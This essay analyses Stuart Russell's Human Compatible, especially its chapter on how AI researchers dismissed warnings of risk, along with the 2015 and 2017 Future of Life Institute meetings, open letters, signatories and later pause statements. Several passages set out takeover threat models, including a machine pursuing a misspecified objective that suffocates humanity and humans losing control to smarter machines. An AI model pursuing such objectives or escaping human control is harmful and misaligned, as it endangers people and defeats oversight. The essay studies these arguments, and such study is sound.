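# Stuart Russell's account in Human Compatible of how AI researchers responded to warnings of risk

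## The book, the meetings of 2015 and 2017, and what the book leaves out

Viking published *Human Compatible: Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*, by the computer scientist Stuart Russell, in October 2019. Russell is a professor at the University of California, Berkeley, and wrote the field's standard textbook, *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, with Peter Norvig. He argues in *Human Compatible* that the present way of building AI will become dangerous if researchers succeed in creating superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms humans across nearly all the abilities that matter for acting in the world. In chapter 6, "The Not-So-Great AI Debate" (pages 145–170 of the first US edition), he collects and answers the arguments that AI researchers, executives and commentators had used to dismiss warnings about AI risk.

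A shorter version, *Many Experts Say We Shouldn't Worry About Superintelligent AI. They're Wrong*, ran that same month in *IEEE Spectrum*, an engineering magazine. In it Russell writes that, with so much at stake, one would expect the great minds of the day to be debating the risk seriously. He adds that, as far as he knows, they are not yet doing so, and that "a great deal of effort has gone into various forms of denial". He does not mention in the chapter that by then he had spent nearly five years organising meetings and signing statements about AI safety, some of them alongside the people he criticises.

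### Russell's route to the subject

Russell and Norvig ended the first edition of their AI textbook, written in the mid-1990s, with a section headed "What If We Do Succeed?" They wrote that success might turn out well or badly, and came to no firm conclusion. Russell writes in *Human Compatible* (pp. 1–4) that by the third edition, in 2010, some people were arguing that superhuman AI might be a bad thing, but most of them were outside mainstream AI research. By 2013 he had decided that the question belonged in mainstream research.

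Russell tried the idea on the public in November 2013, in a talk at the Dulwich Picture Gallery in south London. Most of the audience were retired people without scientific training. He offered them five candidates for the biggest event in humanity's future: everyone dies, everyone lives forever, people learn to travel faster than light, a superior alien civilisation visits, or people invent superintelligent AI. He chose superintelligent AI because it could help to prevent human extinction and might deliver immortality and faster-than-light travel, if those are possible. Then he asked the audience to imagine a message from the aliens saying they would arrive in thirty to fifty years. He thought this would cause pandemonium, whereas the prospect of superintelligent AI had produced very little reaction.

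In April 2014 Russell repeated the point in a *Huffington Post* article written with the physicists Stephen Hawking, Max Tegmark and Frank Wilczek. They wrote it in response to *Transcendence*, a film about an AI researcher whose uploaded mind threatens to take over the world. The article included a line from the Dulwich talk, that success in AI would be the biggest event in human history and perhaps the last. From then on Russell was publicly committed to the view that his own field might endanger humanity.

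### Three ideas that the chapter assumes

Russell calls the ordinary way of building AI the *standard model*. People give a machine a fixed objective, and it looks for the actions that best achieve it. His example is software that selects items for a social-media feed to get users to click. The software can show people what they already like, but a learning algorithm can get more clicks by pushing users towards tastes and opinions that make their clicks easier to predict. In the magazine version, Russell says this has already had disastrous consequences for democracies, but he gives no evidence for the claim there.

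The *King Midas problem* arises when people give a machine an objective that is not what they really want, and the machine pursues it. Midas asked for everything he touched to turn to gold, and that included his food and his family. In Russell's modern version, people ask a machine to reverse the acidification of the oceans but don't specify that the air must stay breathable. The machine works correctly and finds a fast chemical reaction that does the job, but the reaction uses up so much of the oxygen in the air that everyone suffocates.

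Russell's third idea, the *gorilla problem*, is the question of whether humans can keep control in a world that contains machines more intelligent than they are. Gorillas could not keep control in a world with humans, and their survival now depends on what humans decide. The King Midas problem explains why intelligent machines could do harm, which the gorilla comparison alone does not. A wrong objective does more damage, and is harder for people to correct, as the machine pursuing it becomes more capable. Russell therefore wants researchers to replace the standard model rather than give up on AI.

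### Puerto Rico, the open letter and the grants

Tegmark, one of Russell's co-authors in April 2014, also co-founded the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a non-profit that began work that year on the dangers of powerful technologies. Its first large meeting on AI took place in San Juan, Puerto Rico, from 2 to 5 January 2015. According to FLI's *AI safety conference in Puerto Rico* (2015), the organisers admitted no journalists and barred participants from sharing one another's statements without permission. Russell sat on the eleven-person scientific organising committee with Norvig and the three founders of the AI company DeepMind. On the opening morning he gave one of four review talks, titled "The long-term future of (artificial) intelligence". A session the next day asked whether an "intelligence explosion", a runaway process of machines improving machines, was science or fiction. Its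 speakers included Elon Musk and the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who had made the case for taking the risk seriously in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*.

FLI announced an open letter on 11 January (Galef, 2015, *AI Leaders Sign Open Letter*). That day, the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) in Cambridge, which had helped support the Puerto Rico meeting, counted over 70 signatories in its *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015) and listed Russell first. Nearly 7,000 people had signed by the time *AI Magazine* printed the letter in its winter issue as *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015). The Future of Life Institute's online copy (2015), under the same title, gives the number as over 8,000 in its text and 11,251 on its counter.

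The letter is four paragraphs long and mild. Its signatories agree that AI is progressing steadily and could bring huge benefits, and they recommend more research on making it "robust and beneficial". They add that "our AI systems must do what we want them to do", which is close to Russell's concern with objectives. But the letter does not mention superintelligence, extinction or loss of human control. The nearest thing to a warning is a phrase about avoiding "potential pitfalls", so someone who thought the fear of superintelligence absurd could sign it in good conscience.

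A longer document of research priorities, by Russell, Tegmark and Daniel Dewey (2015), accompanied the letter, and *AI Magazine* printed it in the same issue. Its topics include economics, law, philosophy, computer security and formal methods, which are mathematical techniques for proving that a program behaves as specified.

Within days, on 15 January, CSER (2015) announced that Musk had provided $10 million for a research programme managed by FLI. Kumar (2015) reported in *New International Grants Program Jump-Starts Research to Ensure AI Remains Beneficial* that Musk decided to do so after seeing so many leading researchers on the letter. On 1 July FLI named 37 teams, chosen from nearly 300 applicants, to share about $7 million. Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, had recommended $1,186,000 of this funding. Three of the projects, including one at Berkeley, dealt with machines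 that learn what people prefer by observing their behaviour. Russell, who was one of the grant winners, bases the remedy he proposes in the later chapters of *Human Compatible* on the same idea.

### Asilomar, January 2017

The grant winners presented their work two years later at Asilomar, a conference centre in California. *Beneficial AI 2017* (Conn, 2017) lists a workshop for the funded projects, where Russell spoke on teaching machines human values, followed by a larger conference from 5 to 8 January. IIIM (2017), an Icelandic research institute whose director took part, reported 150 participants. Russell was again on the organising committee, which had seven members. He spoke on the first morning and joined a panel on what would follow if researchers built human-level AI.

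The 2017 meeting produced the 23 Asilomar AI Principles. Staff at the Future of Life Institute drafted a list from existing reports and revised it after surveying the attendees, and small groups then reworked it at the meeting. In a final survey, at least 90 per cent of participants supported each of the 23 principles, according to the institute's *A Principled AI Discussion in Asilomar* (2017).

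The Future of Life Institute's *Asilomar AI Principles* (2017) go much further than the 2015 letter. They warn against strong assumptions about the upper limits of future AI (number 19), call for planning and mitigation of "catastrophic or existential risks" in proportion to their expected impact (number 21), and reserve superintelligence for the benefit of all humanity (number 23). Someone who thinks the expected impact is near zero can accept number 21 and do almost nothing. Daniel Weld, a University of Washington computer scientist who signed the principles, told the institute that he agreed with number 19 but that it bothered him. He thought it distracted from nearer problems such as job losses. The institute's page for the principles lists 1,200 AI and robotics researchers and 2,342 other people as signatories, and has a counter at 5,720.

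### Who signed

In chapter 6, Russell criticizes several AI researchers, including Yann LeCun, who ran Facebook's AI laboratory; Oren Etzioni, chief executive of the Allen Institute for AI; Andrew Ng, then at the Chinese company Baidu; and the roboticist Rodney Brooks.

LeCun and Etzioni were among the first to sign the 2015 letter. *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*, published in *AI Magazine*, lists the first signatories in order of signing, with Russell first, LeCun eleventh and Etzioni fifteenth. Ng and Brooks are not on that list or among the prominent signatories that the Future of Life Institute displays. The two lists cover only a small part of the thousands who signed, so this is weak evidence that Ng and Brooks did not sign.

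Judging by the Future of Life Institute's booklet of participants' biographies, *The Future of AI* (2015), none of the four went to Puerto Rico. Three of them went to Asilomar in 2017. Conn lists a talk by LeCun, a panel on human-level AI with LeCun and Etzioni, and a panel on automation and work with Ng. Brooks is in neither the programme nor the list of attendees. The 90 per cent figure is for the participants as a group, so it does not show which principles LeCun, Etzioni or Ng supported.

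### What chapter 6 omits, and when its sources spoke

Russell mentions none of these events in chapter 6 or in its notes, and the book's index has no entry for them. FLI does appear in a note to chapter 5 and in an image credit. The name Asilomar also appears in the book, but it refers to the 1973 and 1975 meetings at which biologists discussed the hazards of recombinant DNA.

The chapter presents LeCun and Etzioni only as people who dismiss the risk, and does not mention that both had joined Russell in calling for research on making AI safe. Signing the letter while dismissing the risk is not evidence of bad faith, because the letter committed nobody to a view about superintelligence. Etzioni could publish a dismissal in December 2014, sign in January 2015 and publish another in 2016 without contradicting himself. The omission matters more for Russell's remark that he knew of no serious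 debate, because he had helped to organise two conferences at which people debated exactly this, and held a grant from a programme meant to find solutions.

Russell arranges the chapter by argument, so the dates of his sources are easy to miss, but they are in his notes on pages 312–313. Besides the four researchers, he cites the philosophers John Searle and Luciano Floridi, the psychologist Steven Pinker, the technology writer Kevin Kelly, Facebook's chief executive Mark Zuckerberg and the IBM executive David Kenny. He also uses an article in *Popular Science*, a debate at the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF, a Washington think tank), and "Artificial Intelligence and Life in 2030", the 2016 report of Stanford University's One Hundred Year Study on AI (AI100). The table's third column is blank for sources that are not on FLI's lists of prominent signatories and participants.

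| Date | Source | Part in the FLI events |
|---|---|---|
| October 2014 | Searle | |
| December 2014 | Etzioni | Signed the letter a month later; at Asilomar 2017 |
| January 2015 | *Popular Science* | |
| March 2015 | Ng | At Asilomar 2017 |
| June 2015 | ITIF debate | |
| September 2015 | LeCun | Had signed the letter; at Asilomar 2017 |
| 2015 | Pinker | |
| May 2016 | Floridi | |
| September 2016 | Etzioni | As above |
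| 2016 | AI100 report | |
| April 2017 | Kelly | |
| June 2017 | Kenny | |
| July 2017 | Zuckerberg | |
| October 2017 | Brooks | |
| 2019 | Pinker | |

Searle's piece and the first of Etzioni's came out before the letter, so the chapter is not a record of reactions to it. The chapter is also not purely a record of what AI researchers thought, since only six of its fifteen entries are statements by AI researchers in their own name, if the AI100 report counts as one. Other arguments in the chapter are unattributed. Russell gives three of these in the magazine version, including the claim that calculators are superhuman at arithmetic and have not taken over the world, and says they are a few of the dozens he had read or heard at conferences.

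Russell organizes his account under four headings. *Denial* covers replies that there is no real risk, for instance because superintelligence is impossible or too far off. *Deflection* covers replies that grant the risk but argue for doing or saying nothing about it. Under *tribalism*, he argues that clever people reason badly on this subject because they are loyal to a pro-technology or an anti-technology camp. "Can't we just" covers quick fixes such as switching the machine off or sealing it in a box. The headings overlap. Russell treats the off switch as a quick fix in the book, but it appears among the forms of denial in *IEEE Spectrum*.

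## Arguments that there is no real risk

Russell discusses five kinds of denial on pages 146–154. He allows that there might be a reasonable objection to the view that badly designed superintelligent machines would endanger humanity, but writes that he has yet to see one. To support this claim, he has to answer the strongest versions of the arguments, not only the versions people give in interviews.

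Scott Alexander, a blogger whom Russell cites in the chapter, points out in Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* (2020) that Russell defends a modest claim: if technology keeps advancing, machines will at some point become smarter than people, and this might be worth worrying about. Bostrom often assumes the change will be very fast, but Russell does not. A modest claim is easier to defend, but defending it successfully shows only that the risk is not zero.

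### Five remarks without names

Russell calls his first group of arguments "instantly regrettable remarks". He attributes them to well-known AI researchers, whom he doesn't name because he thinks they might want to take the remarks back.

Two of the remarks compare AI to things that surpass humans in a single ability. One is that superhuman AI is no cause for worry, because calculators are superhuman at arithmetic and have not taken over the world. The other is that nobody needs to prove that AI systems are safe, because horses are superhumanly strong and nobody asks for proof that they are safe. Russell replies that neither skill at arithmetic nor physical strength enables something to take over the world. He is right, since superintelligence by definition covers the abilities that matter for acting in the world.

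Another researcher argued by induction that no machine will ever kill millions of people, because none ever has. Russell answers that there is a first time for everything. A fuller answer is that no machine has yet outperformed people at acting in the world, so the historical record is no guide to what such a machine would do.

The next argument is that intelligence, like any physical quantity, cannot be infinite, so concerns about superintelligence are overblown. Russell replies that superintelligence need not be infinite to cause trouble, and that physics allows computers billions of times more powerful than the brain. Kevin Kelly, the founding editor of *Wired*, puts the point better in *The Myth of a Superhuman AI*, published on The Technium, where he asks why the limit of intelligence could not be at the human level or only a little above it. Russell's figure for computing power does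 not settle this question, because he writes earlier in the book (p. 78) that faster machines just give the wrong answer more quickly. But Kelly's list of possible minds includes one like a human mind that answers faster, and many copies of such a mind might still be hard to control.

The last argument is that superintelligence, like a black hole appearing near the Earth, would end the species but is too unlikely to worry about. Russell asks what people would say if most of the world's physicists were trying to make a black hole. This is a good reply because the chance of superintelligence depends on what people try to build, and many people are trying to build superintelligence.

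Russell doesn't name the speakers, so nobody can check whether they qualified what they said. The others he criticizes are on record, and several of them were more careful than he suggests.

### Kelly and the many dimensions of intelligence

Kelly argues that intelligence consists of many kinds of thinking, with no common scale for ranking one mind above another. He concludes that "smarter than humans" is a meaningless concept. Russell comments that this conclusion wipes away all concerns about superintelligence "in a single stroke".

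Russell replies that a machine might exceed people on every dimension, which would make it smarter even by Kelly's standard. His case for risk does not depend on this, however. Chimpanzees probably have better short-term memory than humans, even for sequences of digits, so by Kelly's argument humans are not smarter than chimpanzees. Yet chimpanzees survive only because humans let them.

One mind can be said to dominate another if it is at least as good at every ability and better at one or more. Humans are better than chimpanzees at language but worse at recalling digits, so neither dominates the other. Kelly is right that comparing minds ability by ability does not, on its own, rank them. But control depends on who gets their way when goals conflict, and some abilities matter far more for that than others. Humans control the fate of chimpanzees without dominating them in this sense, and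 a machine could control the fate of humans in the same way.

The reply therefore defeats the step from "no single scale" to "no danger", but the premise could still be true. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, a philosophy paper, defends a view much like Kelly's, that no single quantity captures general intelligence. It nevertheless defines general intelligence by success, as the ability to reach many kinds of goal in many kinds of surroundings. That is close to Russell's definition (p. 9), which measures a machine's intelligence by how well its actions are likely to serve its objectives.

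Russell leaves out the parts of Kelly's essay that might be harder for him to answer. Kelly argues that engineers always face trade-offs, so no single machine will do everything better than people do. He also attacks what he calls "thinkism", the belief that only a lack of intelligence holds back progress. A cell's metabolism takes the same time however clever the biologist is, and physicists learn nothing new about particles without building a collider. The chimpanzee example weakens the point about trade-offs, since humans took control without being best at everything. But it doesn't address the point about experiments, which bears on how fast a superintelligent machine could gain power.

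Kelly ends by granting that he could be wrong and that a runaway superhuman AI is possible, though he thinks it highly unlikely. He calls it a remote existential threat worth considering, and agrees that people should engineer friendly AIs. He compares it to an asteroid strike, saying that society should support the people who look for asteroids but should not let asteroids govern its policy on climate change or city planning. He and Russell disagree mainly about how likely the danger is and how much attention it deserves.

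### Did AI researchers call superhuman AI impossible?

One argument is that superhuman AI poses no risk because it is impossible to build. Russell notes that philosophers and mathematicians have called it impossible since before the field had a name, and that AI researchers have always resisted them. He was surprised to find the claim in the AI100 report. To his knowledge, it was the first time that serious AI researchers had publicly called human-level or superhuman AI impossible. He compares this to leading cancer biologists announcing that they had always known there would never be a cure.

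The words come from the overview of AI100's *Artificial Intelligence and Life in 2030* (2016), where the seventeen-member study panel contrasts AI with its portrayal in films and novels. The panel wrote that outside the movies there is "no race of superhuman robots on the horizon or probably ...". Russell quotes this accurately, but his paraphrase drops "probably", replaces a race of robots with AI in general, and adds human-level AI, which the sentence does not mention.

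The panel's sentence could mean that no machine could ever surpass people, or only that the robot armies of the cinema are a fantasy. The milder reading fits the panel's brief better, because the standing committee had asked it about life in a typical North American city by 2030. But the phrase "probably even possible" is not limited to any date, and the panel could have left it out. The sentence is careless, and Russell was entitled to object to it, but it is weak evidence for the charge that a group of leading researchers had declared their field's goal unattainable. Etzioni and Brooks were both on the panel, and the wording does not show what either of them thought about human-level AI.

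Russell's claim that the AI100 report was the first time is also doubtful. In March 2015, Popular Science's *Why Artificial Intelligence Will Not Obliterate Humanity* reported that LeCun stressed that human-level AI was a difficult, "if not hopeless", goal. The phrase may be the journalist's rather than LeCun's, but it appeared a year and a half before the AI100 report.

Russell is more convincing on the substance. He asks what evidence there could be that no possible arrangement of atoms outperforms the human brain. The brain is itself an arrangement of atoms, and it did not evolve to be the best possible one. This refutes the claim that machines that outperform the brain are impossible in principle, but not the view that people will never manage to build them.

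Russell answers that view with a story from physics. On 11 September 1933 Ernest Rutherford, the leading nuclear physicist of the day, dismissed the prospect of extracting energy from atoms as "moonshine". Leo Szilard read the report in *The Times* the next morning, went for a walk, and thought of the neutron-induced chain reaction. Russell concludes that it is foolish to bet against human ingenuity. But one case cannot show how often experts are too pessimistic, and Russell himself gives two in which they were too optimistic (p. 76). The history therefore supports uncertainty about dates more than confidence in success. Herbert Simon predicted in 1960 that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do, and Marvin Minsky expected in 1967 that the problem of artificial intelligence would be substantially solved within a generation.

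### Too soon to worry

The AI100 panel also found "no cause for concern that AI is an imminent threat to humankind". Russell calls this a straw man, since the case for concern does not rest on imminence, and he quotes Bostrom making the same point in *Superintelligence*. But the panel was answering what it called the more fantastic predictions in the popular press. Some newspapers did predict imminent doom, so the panel's statement is a fair reply to them, though it does not address Bostrom's argument.

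Andrew Ng's version became famous. In early 2015 he said in Splinter's *The case against killer robots* that he did not work on preventing AI from turning evil for the same reason that he did not work on overpopulation on Mars. He thought AI might turn evil in hundreds or perhaps thousands of years, too far off for him to know how to work on it productively. Higginbotham (2016) reports in *The Google of China Says Robots Will Take Your Job* that Ng repeated the comparison at a San Francisco conference in March 2016. He also used it in Stanford's *Andrew Ng*, again with a horizon of hundreds or thousands of years for sentient machines. Russell adds that Ng later changed Mars to Alpha Centauri.

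Russell answers that the time to start work depends on both when the problem will arrive and how long a solution will take. If astronomers found a large asteroid due to hit the Earth in 2069, nobody would wait until 2068 to start work on a solution. He also thinks Mars is the wrong comparison, because nobody is trying to move billions of people there, while companies and governments are spending heavily to make AI more capable. In his view, a better analogy would be a plan to move humanity to Mars with no thought for what people would breathe on arrival.

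Unlike the asteroid, superintelligence has no known arrival date. If it arrives in year *T* and preparation takes *L* years, the latest safe year to start is *T* − *L*. At a World Economic Forum meeting in 2015, Russell guessed that *T* would probably fall within his children's lifetime, which he puts at about eighty years in the book (p. 77). For *L*, the World Economic Forum's *Two mistakes about the threat from artificial intelligence* (2014) estimates that a good outcome would take several decades of research and coordination.

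Suppose, for illustration, that in 2015 there was a 20 per cent chance of arrival in 30 years, a 60 per cent chance in 80 and a 20 per cent chance in 130. Suppose also that preparation takes either 20 or 50 years, with equal probability, whatever the arrival date. On average, arrival is 80 years away and preparation takes 35 years, so a planner who looked only at averages would wait 45 years and start in 2060.

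| Work starts | Chance of finishing too late |
|---|---|
| 2015 | 10% |
| 2025 | 10% |
| 2035 | 20% |
| 2060 | 50% |

If work starts in 2060, a 20-year effort ends in 2080, which is too late only if superintelligence arrives in 2045, a probability of 20 per cent. A 50-year effort ends in 2110, which is too late if superintelligence arrives in 2045 or 2095, a combined probability of 80 per cent. The chance of finishing too late is the average of the two, 50 per cent. A distant expected date is therefore a poor reason to wait when the date is uncertain. But in this example, waiting until 2025 does not raise the chance of finishing too late, so Russell's argument does not prove that work must always begin at once.

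The asteroid comparison also doesn't answer Ng's better point. Ng said that he did not know what productive work would look like, and if early work achieves nothing, there is no advantage in starting early. The comparison obscures this difficulty because engineers know what an asteroid is and roughly what it would take to deflect one. Russell could have pointed to the grants of 2015, which paid for research on machines that learn people's preferences. Researchers clearly could find something to do, but it is harder to say whether that work will help to control a superintelligent machine.

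Ng is also discussing a different danger from Russell's. He talks about software turning evil or becoming sentient, and the King Midas problem requires neither.

Russell usually refuses to give dates, and he described his estimate of eighty years as more conservative than the typical researcher's. He had prefaced his answer at the 2015 meeting with "strictly off the record", but less than two hours later the *Daily Telegraph* had published an online story, with pictures of Terminators, about sociopathic robots overrunning humanity within a generation. He was fairly confident of some "breathing space" because he thought several conceptual breakthroughs were still missing, including language and common sense, the cumulative learning of concepts and theories, and the discovery of high-level actions that make long plans manageable (pp. 78–88). As a test of language, he suggested reading everything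 available at the end of 1973 and assessing how the Watergate impeachment would turn out. He also used a school science question about whether gravel, sand, blacktop or grass is best for a roller-skate race.

By late 2026 language models handle both kinds of task. Developers achieved this largely by training neural networks on far more text with far more computing power, whereas Russell had written that more data and bigger computers would not solve the problem. Ng also misjudged the obstacles. In *Chief Scientist at Baidu, Andrew Ng, Explains if Artificial Intelligence Is A Threat*, he saw no realistic path to AI threatening humanity and noted that almost all the value of deep learning came from systems that needed labelled examples. Language models, however, learn mostly from unlabelled text. The AI100 panel had written that each application requires years of focused research and its own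 careful construction, but a single model now translates, writes software and tutors students.

This progress weakens the argument that we can wait because superintelligence is far off, though nobody has built it yet and the progress does not show that machines will escape human control. Russell was wrong about the route AI would take, but his conclusion still holds because he argued for preparing in case progress came sooner than expected.

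### "We're the experts"

The last form of denial Russell describes is an appeal to expertise. It holds that only people who do not build AI are worried about it, and that their worry comes from ignorance. His examples vary more than this summary suggests. In the passage he quotes, Etzioni compares the fear of killer robots to that of the weavers who threw their shoes into mechanical looms, and says that people fear a technology when they do not know how it will affect their livelihoods and sense of self. Even if this explains the fear, it has no bearing on whether the danger is real.

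*Bill Gates Fears A.I., But A.I. Researchers Know Better* (Popular Science, 2015) does appeal to expertise. It contrasts Gates, Musk and Hawking with "genuine A.I. researchers", who it says are not worried about superintelligence sneaking up on them. Russell objects that the article rests on four interviews, and that all four people said the long-term safety of AI was an important issue. Two of them, Dileep George and Scott Phoenix, had founded the same company, Vicarious. The others were LeCun and Yoshua Bengio, another pioneer of deep learning. The writer says he chose the four for their research experience and not for their published opinions. He also concedes that the difference between panic and caution is one of degree, a concession Russell does not mention.

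David Kenny, a vice president at IBM, told Congress in 2017 that anyone who actually does the science of machine intelligence and applies it in business, as IBM had with its Watson system, understands that the technology does not support "fear-mongering". Kenny's company sold Watson, and experience with Watson is little guide to a far more capable machine.

Russell calls the appeal to expertise an ad hominem argument, and adds that it would fail even if expertise were what mattered. Musk and Gates had supervised and invested in AI research, and Alan Turing, Norbert Wiener, I. J. Good and Minsky, all clearly qualified, had raised concerns. He finds it equally odd to call such people Luddites, as the ITIF did when it gave its 2015 Luddite Award to "alarmists" about AI. His list refutes the claim that only outsiders worry, but it doesn't show that the worries are justified. Earlier in the book,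 Russell himself uses Minsky as an example of a bad forecaster.

Russell also cites Slate Star Codex's *AI Researchers On AI Risk*, in which Alexander lists prominent researchers who had made strong statements about extreme risk or a near-term singularity. Because Alexander chose them for those statements, his list cannot show what share of the field agrees with them. Popular Science's *An Open Letter To Everyone Tricked Into Fearing Artificial Intelligence* accepted that some researchers were extremely concerned, but called them an extreme minority.

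Etzioni tried to measure opinion with an anonymous, one-question survey. In March 2016 the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) sent it on his behalf to 193 of its fellows, researchers honoured for long records of achievement. He quoted Bostrom's definition of superintelligence, an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field", and asked when respondents thought "we will achieve" it. Eighty fellows replied, a response rate of 41 per cent. AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey* gives the design and results.

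| Answer | Share | Respondents |
|---|---|---|
| In the next 10 years | 0% | 0 |
| In the next 10–25 years | 7.5% | 6 |
| In more than 25 years | 67.5% | 54 |
| Never | 25% | 20 |

According to BioEdge's *What the experts think of malign superintelligence*, Etzioni added the last two rows together and reported that 92 per cent of respondents thought superintelligence was beyond the foreseeable horizon. He presented this in *MIT Technology Review* as evidence that few experts see AI as a threat to humanity.

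In *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*, Russell and Allan Dafoe, then a political scientist at Yale, replied that the survey had not asked about a threat. Russell himself had taken part and answered "more than 25 years", so Etzioni had in effect counted him among those who saw no danger. Bostrom, too, expected superintelligence later than most of the experts he had surveyed. Dafoe and Russell asked whether people should also ignore climate change because its worst effects are more than 25 years away.

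Their criticism is sound. A forecast of when something will happen is not a judgement about whether it will be dangerous, and "more than 25 years" covers both Russell's eighty years and Ng's thousands. But they go too far when they say that Etzioni's headline could have been that 75 per cent of experts think superintelligence is inevitable, since people can expect something without thinking it inevitable. The 20 fellows who answered "never" are better evidence that some serious researchers doubted the field would ever achieve superintelligence than the AI100 sentence is, although "never" does not have to mean "impossible". The unanimous rejection of the ten-year option was correct, since no machine had met Bostrom's definition by the end of March 2026.

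Etzioni responded on 2 November 2016. He apologised for having quoted an anonymous fellow who compared Bostrom to Donald Trump, and said he and his critics agreed that data was needed and that the media had misrepresented Bostrom's work. He wrote that they still differed on many details and that time would tell. He did not address the complaint that his question had left out the danger.

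## Arguments for leaving the risk alone, and proposed quick fixes

After discussing denial, Russell turns to deflection, which means arguing that an acknowledged risk should be left alone (pp. 154–159), and then to quick fixes such as an off switch (pp. 160–169). He treats the people who propose quick fixes more gently, and admits that he too looked for an easy solution when he first understood the problem.

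### "You can't control research"

People often answer a warning about AI by saying that nobody can ban AI research. Russell thinks this changes the subject, because the person giving the warning usually hasn't asked for a ban, just as a nuclear engineer who worries about containment isn't proposing to ban nuclear physics. He agrees that the remedy would involve constraints on research if the gorilla problem were the only worry. But the King Midas problem calls for better ways of giving machines objectives.

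Scientists have halted promising research before. In the early 1970s biologists began to fear that splicing genes from one organism into another might endanger human health and ecosystems. Their meetings at Asilomar in 1973 and 1975 led to a moratorium, and then to safety guidelines that matched the precautions to the risk of each experiment. The US National Institutes of Health set up a committee to implement the guidelines. Since 2000 the guidelines have also barred funding for heritable changes to the human genome, and over fifty countries have outlawed such changes. Russell considers the restraint almost completely successful, even though the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced in November 2018 that he had edited three human embryos, at least two of which had led to live births.

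In his Slate Star Codex review, Alexander treats the gene-editing rules as an obvious refutation of the claim that nobody can control research. Russell is more guarded and calls the lesson mixed (p. 156). Editing embryos is a specific procedure that needs special equipment and human subjects, in a field that governments already regulate. General-purpose AI has none of these features, and he wrote that nobody had yet devised a plausible form of regulation to curtail AI research. So he largely shares his opponents' doubts about a ban. A ban on superintelligence might also have to be stricter than the one on embryo editing, because a single violation could be catastrophic.

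The economist Robin Hanson, in *Russell's Human Compatible*, a post on Overcoming Bias, took Russell to be asking only for a few people to look into the problem. Russell asked for much more in March 2023, when he signed the Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, an open letter urging all laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. If the laboratories did not agree quickly, the signatories wanted governments to impose a moratorium. A footnote lists human germline modification as one technology that society had already paused.

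The signatories added that they did not want to pause AI development in general, and the Future of Life Institute repeated this in its *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023). Russell told the World Economic Forum that year that people who thought the letter banned AI research had misunderstood it, and that he wanted regulation to have time to catch up. But he also said in the interview that companies should not build AI as generally capable as humans unless they already know how to keep control of it.

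On 22 October 2025 the institute released a shorter statement, which Russell also signed. Its text appears in Hardin (2026), *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*. The signatories want to prohibit the development of superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be built safely and kept under control, and until the public strongly supports building it. Russell commented that this was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a proposal to require adequate safety measures. Another signatory, writing in Asia Times, called it an "unequivocal call for a global ban".

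The wording favours the second reading, because a prohibition that people can later lift is still a prohibition. Russell's description also leaves out the condition of public support. Without that support, the prohibition would stay in place even if every scientist agreed that superintelligence was safe.

This is less of a reversal than it looks. At a Berkeley workshop in 2018, Russell was asked what he would do if he knew superintelligence would arrive within a decade. He answered that he would persuade developers to hold off on building general-purpose agents (p. 162). In June 2020 he debated Pinker on the Future of Life Institute podcast *Steven Pinker and Stuart Russell on the Foundations* (2020). He said he did not find it particularly plausible that AI would destroy humanity, partly because people would probably get early warnings and, if they found no solution, would put very strong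 restrictions on further development.

But Russell's reply in chapter 6 no longer works as written, because some of the people who warn about AI, including Russell, now ask for a legal halt to part of the research. It is therefore fair to ask them how anyone would enforce it. The signatories of the 2023 letter gave part of an answer by proposing that regulators track large pools of computing power, which would give inspectors something physical to look for.

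### "What about the benefits?"

Etzioni complained that predictions of doom often leave out AI's potential benefits, such as fewer medical errors and car accidents. Zuckerberg went further in July 2017, during a public dispute with Musk, and said that anyone arguing against AI was arguing against safer cars and better diagnosis. Russell thinks they have the argument backwards (p. 157). He writes that if AI had no benefits, nobody would pay to develop it and there would be no danger, and that if people fail to deal with the risks, there will be no benefits.

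His evidence for the second point is nuclear power, whose growth collapsed after the accidents at Three Mile Island in 1979, Chernobyl in 1986 and Fukushima in 2011. Russell writes in the book that since 1990 the world has commissioned nuclear plants at about a tenth of the rate before Chernobyl. In the magazine version, he subtracts the plants that closed and finds that net new capacity per year from 1991 to 2010 was also about a tenth of what it was in the years immediately before Chernobyl. Both figures describe how fast the industry grew, so Russell was wrong to tell Pinker in 2020 that the industry itself had shrunk by a factor of ten or more.

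Pinker drew the opposite lesson in that conversation. He said that Three Mile Island killed no one, that the deaths at Fukushima came from a botched evacuation, and that burning fossil fuels kills more people every day than Chernobyl did. He thought the catastrophe was the fear of nuclear power, which kept other countries from building nuclear plants as France had done and so made climate change worse.

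Russell's argument still holds, because an accident can deprive people of a technology's benefits whether or not their reaction is sensible. But he overstates it when he says there will be no benefits at all. He told Pinker that he has a house in France, where nuclear power supplies most of the electricity cheaply and reliably. He also doesn't separate the effect of the accidents from other causes of the slowdown, such as the cost of building plants. Neither of his two points addresses the more modest complaint, close to what Etzioni wrote, that a warning should weigh the harm of delaying a useful technology.

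### Keeping quiet

The AI100 panel warned in 2016 that if society approaches AI "primarily with fear and suspicion", the resulting missteps will slow its development or drive it underground, and will impede work on making it safe. Robert Atkinson, the director of ITIF, argued at its debate in June 2015 that talk of risk was likely to reduce funding. Russell interprets both as saying that people shouldn't mention the risks because doing so would be bad for funding (p. 158). This is fair to Atkinson, but the panel objected to fear and suspicion rather than to discussion of risk, and the passage Russell quotes does not mention money.

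Russell replies that if nobody knew about the risks, nobody would fund or carry out research on reducing them. Musk's announcement of $10 million for safety research in January 2015, within days of the open letter, supports him. But that letter was mild, so the episode is poor evidence about the effect of more alarming talk.

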